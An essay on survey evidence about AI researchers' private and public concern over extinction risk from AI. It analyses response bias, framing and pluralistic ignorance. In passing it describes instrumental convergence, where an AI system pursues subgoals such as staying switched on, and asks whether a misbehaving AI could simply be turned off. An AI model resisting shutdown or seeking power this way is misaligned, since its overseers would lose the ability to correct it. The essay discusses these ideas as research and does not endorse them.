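# Survey evidence on AI researchers' private concern about AI risk and the field's perceived consensus

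## The claim that AI researchers' concern goes unvoiced, and what would show it

Some AI researchers think that AI could lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity (an extinction-level outcome). Others consider the idea fanciful, or a distraction from the harms AI already causes. In the long argument over whether researchers are more worried than they let on, people have tended to conflate three separate questions: how many researchers hold each view, how many say so openly, and how many colleagues they think agree with them.

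### Where the claim comes from

Around 2015, when Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were warning about superintelligent machines, a common reply in the press was that people who worked on AI knew better. For example, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) claimed that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". Scott Alexander responded that May with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander complained that such articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, and listed prominent researchers who had voiced concern. One of them was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Russell also wrote that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously".

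Katja Grace leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series of large surveys of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace writes that people have often assumed or said that "nobody who works in AI is worried" about existential risk from the technology. If that were true, she argues, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. The survey answers disprove it, since the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or more in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds.

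Grace's claim is quite modest, since a few dozen worried researchers would be enough to refute "nobody", whether or not any of them had kept quiet. A stronger version, which asserts a gap between what people think and what they say publicly, spread worldwide in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the post along with agreeing replies from staff at several laboratories.

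In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue nearly the opposite. They describe a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" that plays up extreme promises and threats. They asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. On this account, people who follow the news would think AI researchers are more preoccupied with extinction than they are. Some commentators suggest a motive for the emphasis on extinction. The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself", and Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings also advertise the technology's power.

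The two camps contradict each other less than it seems, partly because they compare researchers' views with public conversations from different times. In 2015 journalists who wanted an expert often quoted a sceptic. By the summer of 2024, when the London team ran its survey, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public warning about extinction. Even if researchers' private opinions had not changed in between, public discussion could have seemed to understate their concern in 2015 and exaggerate it in 2024. The two surveys also define worry differently. A researcher can put a 5% chance on an extinction-level outcome and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, so both surveys could describe the same person correctly.

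### Three quantities

Here, *private belief* means what a researcher reports when the answer is anonymous or confidential. *Public speech* is what the same researcher says under their own name, in interviews, posts, papers and open letters. *Perceived consensus* is what researchers or outsiders think most of the field believes.

Any two of these can differ, and social scientists have names for the important mismatches. *Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when many members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly think that few others do. Because it is an error about other people, evidence for it has to include someone's estimate of what others think. *Preference falsification* is misrepresenting one's private view in public because of social pressure. A person can do this while knowing what everyone else thinks. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987 and built a theory of political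 upheaval on it in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*.

Kuran distinguishes preference falsification, which is expressing a view one doesn't hold, from self-censorship, which is withholding one's view. A worried researcher who tells a reporter that AI risk is science fiction, for fear of looking like a crank, is falsifying, while one who never brings the subject up is only staying silent. A silent researcher may also have no opinion to hide, since most people in any technical field spend their days on narrower questions.

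That last possibility deserves more weight than talk of secret fear usually gives it. *Diary of a Doomer*, a 2026 memoir by a researcher in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm), recalls conversations with strangers at conferences around 2016. When asked whether they worried that AI might kill everyone, they tended to say that they didn't really, and that they mostly thought about their own research area. The author found this bizarre and compared it to the politeness people show a cult member. These were private conversations with someone who would have welcomed an admission of worry, yet few people admitted any. This is one person's memory, and people may be less candid with a stranger at a conference than in an anonymous survey, but it counts against the idea that most of the field was already frightened and hiding it.

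Some researchers also sincerely disagreed at first and later changed their minds. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, seems to be one of them. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), he complained of "crazy people out there who believe these claims of extreme danger". Eight years later he signed the best-known public warning about extinction. *Diary of a Doomer* describes him moving by steps, from something like "this is nonsense" to calling it a valid concern that a few people should study while most attended to more pressing problems. The 2015 article also mentions a fear of putting off investors and students, which is the kind of pressure Kuran had in mind, but a motive for hiding a belief does not show that Bengio held it.

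Researchers may also accept the argument for AI risk without being worried about it. Commenting in 2017 on the first ESPAI survey, Slate Star Codex noted that a large share of respondents accepted the basic argument, but very few ranked the risk among the field's most important problems. The post offered two readings, and in the gloomier one, researchers grant the premises but don't become concerned. If so, whether they count as "privately worried" depends on which question they are asked.

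### One hundred researchers

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 40 privately worry about an extinction-level outcome, and 5 of those 40 have said so in public. All 100 are asked how many researchers in the field they think are worried, and the typical guess takes one of three values.

| Typical guess | Privately worried | Speaking out | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 5 | Pluralistic ignorance: concern is four times as common as people think |
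| 40 | 40 | 5 | Silence without misperception: people keep quiet and know that others do too |
| 60 | 40 | 5 | Overestimated concern: people think the field more worried than it is |

In all three rows, an anonymous opinion survey gives 40 and a count of public statements gives 5. The rows differ only in the guess, so the finding that 35 worried people have stayed quiet is compatible with all of them.

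The average guess can also mislead. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers are worried, and all 100 guess how many are. If the 60 unworried researchers guess 10 and the 40 worried ones guess 40, the average is 22. That suggests researchers in general underestimate the concern, although the worried ones guessed correctly. Pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense requires the worried researchers themselves to guess low, so a good study reports the guesses of worried and unworried researchers separately.

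Preference falsification occurs among the 35 worried researchers who don't voice their concern. Suppose 20 of them never mention the subject and 15 dismiss it when a journalist calls. If 20 of the 60 unworried researchers also dismiss it, sincerely, the journalist has 35 dismissals and 5 warnings, a ratio of seven to one, from a field that splits 60 to 40. The quotations alone don't show which 15 dismissals are insincere.

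Kuran's theory also explains how the views expressed in such a field might change quickly. Each person has a threshold, roughly the number of others who must already have spoken before speaking feels worth the risk. Suppose 3 of the 35 would speak after any sufficiently vivid event, such as a colleague's resignation, and the other 32 have thresholds of 8, 9, 10 and so on up to 39. While only 5 have spoken, the rest stay silent. After a resignation, the 3 come forward, bringing the total to 8. The person whose threshold is 8 then speaks, followed by the person whose threshold is 9, and so on until all 40 have spoken. The number of speakers has grown eightfold, although no one's private belief has changed. A sudden wave of warnings, like the replies to Coxon, is therefore weak evidence that researchers have become more worried. It is also ambiguous evidence of long-hidden worry, because people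 who have only just changed their minds join such waves too, and Kuran notes that once a view has won, people have reason to pretend they always held it.

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. In the middle row of the table, each researcher correctly guesses that 40 are worried, but may still believe that everyone else's guess is 10 and so expect to be seen as odd for speaking up. Researchers can therefore stay silent even when their private estimates are accurate. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the 2023 warning that Bengio signed, acknowledges in its preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and gives as one of its aims to "create common knowledge" of the experts who take them seriously.

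### Which data measure which quantity

On their own, anonymous opinion surveys such as ESPAI and the London survey measure only private belief. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about their own worries but did not ask what they thought their colleagues would say, so the 3% figure cannot show that researchers overestimate one another's concern. The claim about powerful voices rests on comparing researchers' private beliefs with the authors' reading of the public debate.

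Measuring what researchers say publicly requires collecting signed letters, interviews and posts, but a researcher's absence from these is hard to interpret. A letter with several hundred signatures is little evidence of what the thousands who did not sign believe, since some disagreed, some disliked the wording, and some never saw it.

The natural way to measure perceived consensus is a *metasurvey*, which asks people for their own view and for their prediction of how the other respondents will answer. Few exist for AI researchers; the main example is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which covered people who work on language technology. Personal testimony is also evidence of perceived consensus, though readers usually treat it as evidence of private belief. When Russell or Coxon reports what colleagues think in private, they are giving one well-placed person's estimate of other people's views,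 based on whoever chose to confide in them. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company's staff is a random sample of the field.

Preference falsification is the hardest to detect, because detecting it requires a private and a public answer to the same question from comparable people. One way to get the private answer is a list experiment. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive fifth. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the fifth statement, and no individual has revealed a view on it. The gap between that 40% and the share who agree when they must give their names is an estimate of how many people hide their view.

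### Two ways a survey can mislead

*Non-response bias* occurs when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. In the invented field, suppose 20% of the 40 worried researchers fill in the questionnaire but only 10% of the 60 others do. That gives 8 worried respondents and 6 unworried ones, so 57% of respondents are worried, compared with 40% of the field. Similar bias can arise within a questionnaire if people who find a question silly skip it or give up. Grace thinks that AI safety researchers probably do take part in ESPAI more readily than others, but that they are too few to move the median. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise assume some self-selection among their own respondents. A low response rate makes bias possible but does not prove it. The size of the bias depends on how closely people's decision to answer was related to their opinion.

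A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. The 2016 ESPAI survey contains a famous one. The respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2062, but the date moved to 2139 when the question was about every occupation. Slate Star Codex remarked that the two questions are basically the same. Probabilities of extinction can shift even more. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which respondents saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording. Grace doubts that this would replicate widely, and points out that someone who means one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 into a percentage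 box than 5.

A metasurvey avoids part of the framing problem because it asks people the same question about themselves and about others. But non-response is more likely to mislead in a metasurvey. Suppose 14 people reply, 57% of them are worried, and on average they guess that 40% are. This looks like underestimated concern, but if they were guessing about the whole field, and 40% of the field is worried, their guess was exactly right.

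## The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

The ESPAI is the main source of figures on what AI researchers privately believe about extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. Most of the questions are the same as in 2016, so the answers can be compared over seven years.

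### Invitations and replies

The 2016 survey went to people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied (21%). The 2022 survey went to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, and 738 replied (17%). In 2023 AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at those conferences or at four other venues. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied (15%). Adding venues seems to have made little difference to the results, since NeurIPS and ICML authors gave much the same answers in 2023 as the full sample.

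Before the main mailing in 2023, the team offered one small group of researchers $50 and another group nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 to complete the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. In the invitation, the team described the topic as "the future of AI progress", promised to anonymise the results and did not mention risk. They also included links to earlier rounds and some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have guessed more about the survey.

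Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions. This kept the survey short and let the team try different wordings on comparable groups. It also meant that some results rest on only a few hundred answers. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

### Four questions about extinction

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In the first, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

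The second question had three versions, and each respondent got one at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first gave the cause as "future AI advances" and the second as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, new in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

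| Outcome | Answers in 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI's effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | not asked | 5% | 41% |

On the first question the mean was 9% in 2023, well above the median, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

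The median answer to the loss-of-control question is twice the median for the general one, but the difference in responses is small. Few people answered between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share giving 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%. The direction of the difference is still odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause should be no more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

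In the same 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. The two results are compatible. For example, someone might put 15% on an extremely good outcome, 35% on a good one, 25% on a neutral one, 20% on a bad one and 5% on an extremely bad one. That person thinks good outcomes are twice as likely as bad ones but still gives something like extinction a 5% chance. Of the 68% who leaned optimistic, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They make up about a third of all respondents and more than half of everyone who gave 5% or more.

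These people could truthfully tell a journalist that they were optimistic about AI. Many might also feel they have little in common with those who warn about its risks, since 55% of the respondents who were asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Senior researchers gave similar answers to everyone else. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with twenty or more years in their field. Stuart Russell wrote in 2015 of senior colleagues who were privately taking the issue seriously, and the 2023 survey shows that many senior researchers gave it some weight.

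### What respondents wanted done about it

Support for safety research has grown more clearly than fear of extinction. The share of respondents who said society should give it higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The team defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. The examples ranged from research on long-term existential risk to making algorithms easier to interpret, so respondents who were not worried about extinction could easily have agreed.

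The team also gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...", which researchers now call the alignment problem. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A Slate Star Codex post had described the same pattern in the 2016 answers, in which respondents agreed with the argument but did not treat the problem as a priority. The pattern had weakened by 2023, when respondents rated the problem as more important and more urgent than in 2016, though only 13% placed it in the top category of importance.

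When Grace and colleagues presented eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern.

Respondents were also split over how fast AI should advance. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress (5% much slower), 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress (16% much faster).

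### Changes over time

The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

The change between 2022 and 2023 is more surprising. Public warnings about AI increased, while respondents' private estimates of the danger, if anything, went down. Between the surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and thousands of people signed two widely publicised letters about AI's dangers. Respondents also moved their forecast of the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of being feasible from 2060 to 2047. Yet the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%.

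AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025, and they do not appear to be out yet. The latest ESPAI opinions therefore date from October 2023, a long time ago in this field, and researchers may well have become more worried since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result and the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023 don't measure a trend, because stopping frontier development and slowing all AI progress are different proposals.

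### The 85% who did not reply

Critics of the ESPAI most often point to its response rate, suspecting that unconcerned researchers ignored the invitation. Grace replies that 15% is normal for a survey of this size. That is a fair defence of the team's effort, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

The exact median is fairly fragile, because a modest difference in response rates between concerned researchers and others could distort it. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the true share among everyone contacted was only half, then by a rough calculation about 17% of the people with that view replied, against about 13% of the rest. Any larger gap would put the true median below 5%. Differences of that size are quite possible. When Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of respondents and non-respondents, people working in industry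 were only 61% as common among the respondents. The evidence that a large group is concerned is much less fragile. Even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply, about a third of the field would still put the chance at 5% or more.

It is harder to establish whether such a bias existed. The vague invitation gave sceptics little reason to stay away. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 saw questions and left without answering any, but they could look at only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who started answering, 95% finished, compared with 73% in 2022, so the completion rate is much weaker evidence against bias in the earlier round.

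The demographic checks are mostly reassuring. Industry and academic researchers had the same 5% median. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% on the direct extinction questions, and researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, so their lower response rate would have reduced the overall result. But two researchers with the same employer and citation count can disagree completely about extinction, so matching on such traits can't rule out that people with certain opinions were more likely to reply.

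Grace's best evidence comes from people with little prior interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest option included the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and the next was for people with whom it had come up in conversation a few times. AI Impacts reports that respondents who chose either of these also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, so activists rushing to fill in the survey can't explain the headline number. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal".

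This check removes enthusiasts from the sample, but it can't account for sceptics who refused to take part. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain their decision. Twelve people used it, and two of them said they feared consequences of such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive is.

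### Funders and vague scenarios

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both major funders of work on AI risk, paid for the research. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. The article relays critics' complaint that this focus distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. It also objects that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea of an existential threat.

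Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce bias for the funders' sake. This addresses deliberate distortion, but funders can also influence research by choosing which questions get asked. The critics have a point here, since a group with other interests might never have asked about extinction. But asking about extinction doesn't force anyone to give it a 5% chance. The team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers, so readers can check the results. Half of the respondents also rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction, which limits how far the early questions could have steered them.

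The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven has criticised the scenarios as too vague, and Grace largely concedes this. The team added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to capture futures in which some people survive but humanity has permanently lost its place. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% stands for literal extinction, and headlines about a "5% chance of extinction" are more specific than the survey answers. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster, and Grace suspects that the share for extinction itself is low. Not all respondents seem to have had a hostile AI in mind, either. When Grace and colleagues asked which of eleven traits some advanced AI systems would have by 2043, respondents rated taking actions to gain power the least likely.

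### Whether 5% is a belief

A more basic objection is that the numbers respondents give may not reflect any real belief. The most striking evidence comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which estimates fell nearly a million-fold once people saw examples of rare events and answered in odds. The participants were college graduates, who have less practice with probabilities than AI researchers. In the same 2023 study, specialists gave answers much closer to the ESPAI's. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

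Grace adds that if "5%" meant one in a million, it would be hard to say what the many respondents who wrote 10% or 50% meant. People who had thought longer about the subject, and so had presumably met other examples of unlikely events, gave a higher median on the direct extinction questions, 9% against 5% for those who had thought little. (In the paper's appendix, 71% of the first group also put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, which must be a mistake, since that group's median is listed as 5%.) The higher median may be because thinking about the risk increases people's concern, or because concerned people think about it more.

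These replies make a million-fold error unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The ESPAI's four questions vary the wording but all ask for percentages, so their agreement can't show what researchers would say if asked for odds. Format made a large difference on other topics. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put an even chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Forecasts for automating every task and for automating every occupation, already far apart in 2016, still differed by nearly seventy years.

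The finding about people who had barely considered the subject counters the charge of self-selection, but it also makes the 5% look less like hidden concern. Someone who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines has not been concealing a fear of them, and most likely came up with the number while filling in the form. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They still carry some information, because an expert who found the idea absurd could have entered 0%. That is enough to support Grace's modest claim that confidence that AI will be safe is not the field's default view.

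Hidden concern in the stronger sense requires that respondents were already worried before they took the survey. Those who had thought a great deal about the subject are the most likely to have been worried already, but they may also be the most likely to have talked about it openly.

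## Surveys that asked about risk in other ways

In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers to describe in their own words the one thing that worried them most. People who already worry about a danger can be expected to mention it without prompting.

### What researchers wrote in the box

The London team drew its sample from an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. It collected 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted between January 2020 and February 2024. These had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, with two reminders and no payment for respondents. The final dataset has 4,260 responses from people in at least 92 countries.

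This group is broader than the conference authors who take the ESPAI. It includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer in the text box. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then refined the list to 51 and coded all the answers by hand. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the percentages add up to well over 100%.

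| Selected worries | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth among people's worries about AI, but even the most common worry reached only 10.6%. More than twice as many people named existential risk as said that nothing about AI worried them.

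The 3.4% also depends on how the coders defined their categories. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Adding the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would bring the total to 12% at most, and some of those people surely had milder problems in mind. Malicious use could include catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, but few of the respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific case. At least one of them wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself".

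Karanam answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not". That goes further than the data, because the survey asked only for each person's biggest concern, and people can have several. The result is still evidence against the view that researchers are privately very afraid of AI. Respondents could write whatever they liked, and if a large share of them feared extinction, more than a few per cent would probably have mentioned it.

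O'Donovan and colleagues also found that AI researchers were generally optimistic. In their survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%.

About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

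### Each team's criticism of the other

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they distrust surveys that ask for probabilities. They think that asking researchers for the chance of extinction treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. They cite sociological work suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people slightly further from it.

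This criticism is partly right. Someone who has no idea how likely extinction is must still enter a number or skip the question, and a headline median doesn't show how much the answers vary. The complaint about other ideas of risk is weaker, since the ESPAI also asked respondents to rate everyday harms. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on an assumption about how much harm it will do.

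The objection also affects who takes part. The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, quoted in Scientific American, objects to the framing of the AI Impacts survey (ESPAI) and declined to take it. A sceptic like Dietterich might still answer an open question about worries, so the London survey may include some people the ESPAI missed.

Probability estimates also vary between surveys. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked authors from leading machine learning conferences about the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence, and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The ESPAI median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Zhang's survey asked about machines that could do almost all tasks, while ESPAI asked about machines that could do every task, and this lower threshold in Zhang's survey may explain some of the difference.

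In the same AI Impacts FAQ, Grace criticizes the London survey's methods, saying that it had a 4% response rate compared with the ESPAI's 15%, that the team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, that its choice of population was not transparent, and that it apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys.

Grace was commenting on a 2025 version of the results, and the 2026 paper addresses some of those comments. It explains how the team found and selected authors, and gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Grace's 4% counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed, and is the fairer figure to compare with the ESPAI. Of the 5,318 people who finished, the team kept only those who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. That is a normal ethical rule unrelated to anyone's opinion of AI, although it is strange that a fifth of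 those who finished had not ticked "yes".

O'Donovan and colleagues don't estimate the size of the non-response bias, so the complaint about it is still valid. But the bias would have to be very large to change the main finding. If people whose main worry was existential risk had been only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 7%, still a small minority.

### How 3% and 5% can both be true

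A researcher can take extinction seriously and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, and a whole field can answer the same way. Here is an invented group of 100 researchers:

| Researchers | Chance of an extinction-level outcome | Biggest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | Extinction |
| 30 | 10% | Misinformation |
| 25 | 5% | Jobs |
| 42 | 1% | Misuse |

Of the 100 people, 58 give a probability of at least 5% and 33 give more than 5%, so the median is 5%. Only 3 name extinction as their biggest worry, but nobody has contradicted themselves or hidden anything.

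The answers from the 30 people in the second row still seem odd. A 10% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected 800 million deaths, and it is hard to see how misinformation could be worse. One explanation is that people don't rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. Many of us, for example, spend more time worrying about next week's deadline than about our own death, even though death is certain. Another is that the 10% is a non-attitude, an answer that doesn't reflect a real opinion. Each explanation is probably true of some researchers, but we can't distinguish between them using either survey.

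The ESPAI's extinction questions measure how likely researchers think an outcome is once someone has raised it, while the London question measures what comes to mind first. Neither measures how strongly a typical researcher worries about extinction, which would require everyone to rate that worry on a scale. Grace and colleagues' question about eleven possible harms comes closest, and false information also drew the most concern there. The two surveys' results differ much less when their questions are similar.

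### Whether unfamiliarity explains the scepticism

Neither survey reveals much about why researchers hold their views. In March 2022 the researcher Vael Gates began to address this with structured interviews of around 100 AI experts. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for the experts' reactions. Gates reported that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by people in their own field to more philosophical writing.

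*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) based a survey on 42 of those interviews. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, then turned the most common ones into nine statements for people to agree or disagree with. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that also funded the study.

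About 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Safety researchers alone don't explain this figure, because about three-quarters of the other respondents must also have agreed. But the statement is about professional duty, and people can agree with it without feeling much concern themselves. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think, reasonably, that engineers should pay attention to unlikely disasters and that the press exaggerates them.

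Field also tested respondents' knowledge of concepts including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. This idea is central to the argument that an AI system could become dangerous without anyone giving it a harmful goal. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

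People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

Differences in familiarity with concepts such as instrumental convergence may help explain why researchers disagree about AI risk, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Only around 23 people knew the concept well, and 29% of them expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. If three more of the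 23 had agreed, the difference would have disappeared.

Even a solid correlation would not establish the cause. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worry about AI, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it and pick up the vocabulary. A career in AI safety brings both the vocabulary and the concern, so the ten or so safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the pattern by themselves.

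Field ran an experiment in which respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt from Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

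If people were sceptical mainly because they did not know the arguments, reading one might have had a larger effect. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, and a short passage is a poor substitute for years of familiarity. Some written comments suggest real disagreement. One respondent complained that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph", and more reading in AI safety would not necessarily remove that objection.

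### How fast AI should develop

Some surveys asked about policy, which doesn't require researchers to estimate probabilities or rank their worries. In the London survey, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Researchers could disagree and still be content with the current speed. Field asked when people should build AGI, and most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while academics and industry researchers were divided.

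Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 that a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but the question was about a different proposal from the one in the 2023 ESPAI and may have had different answer options. In 2023, 27% chose the current speed. If they had had to choose between slower and faster, and six in ten had picked slower, the total for slower would have risen from 35% to 51% without anyone changing their mind.

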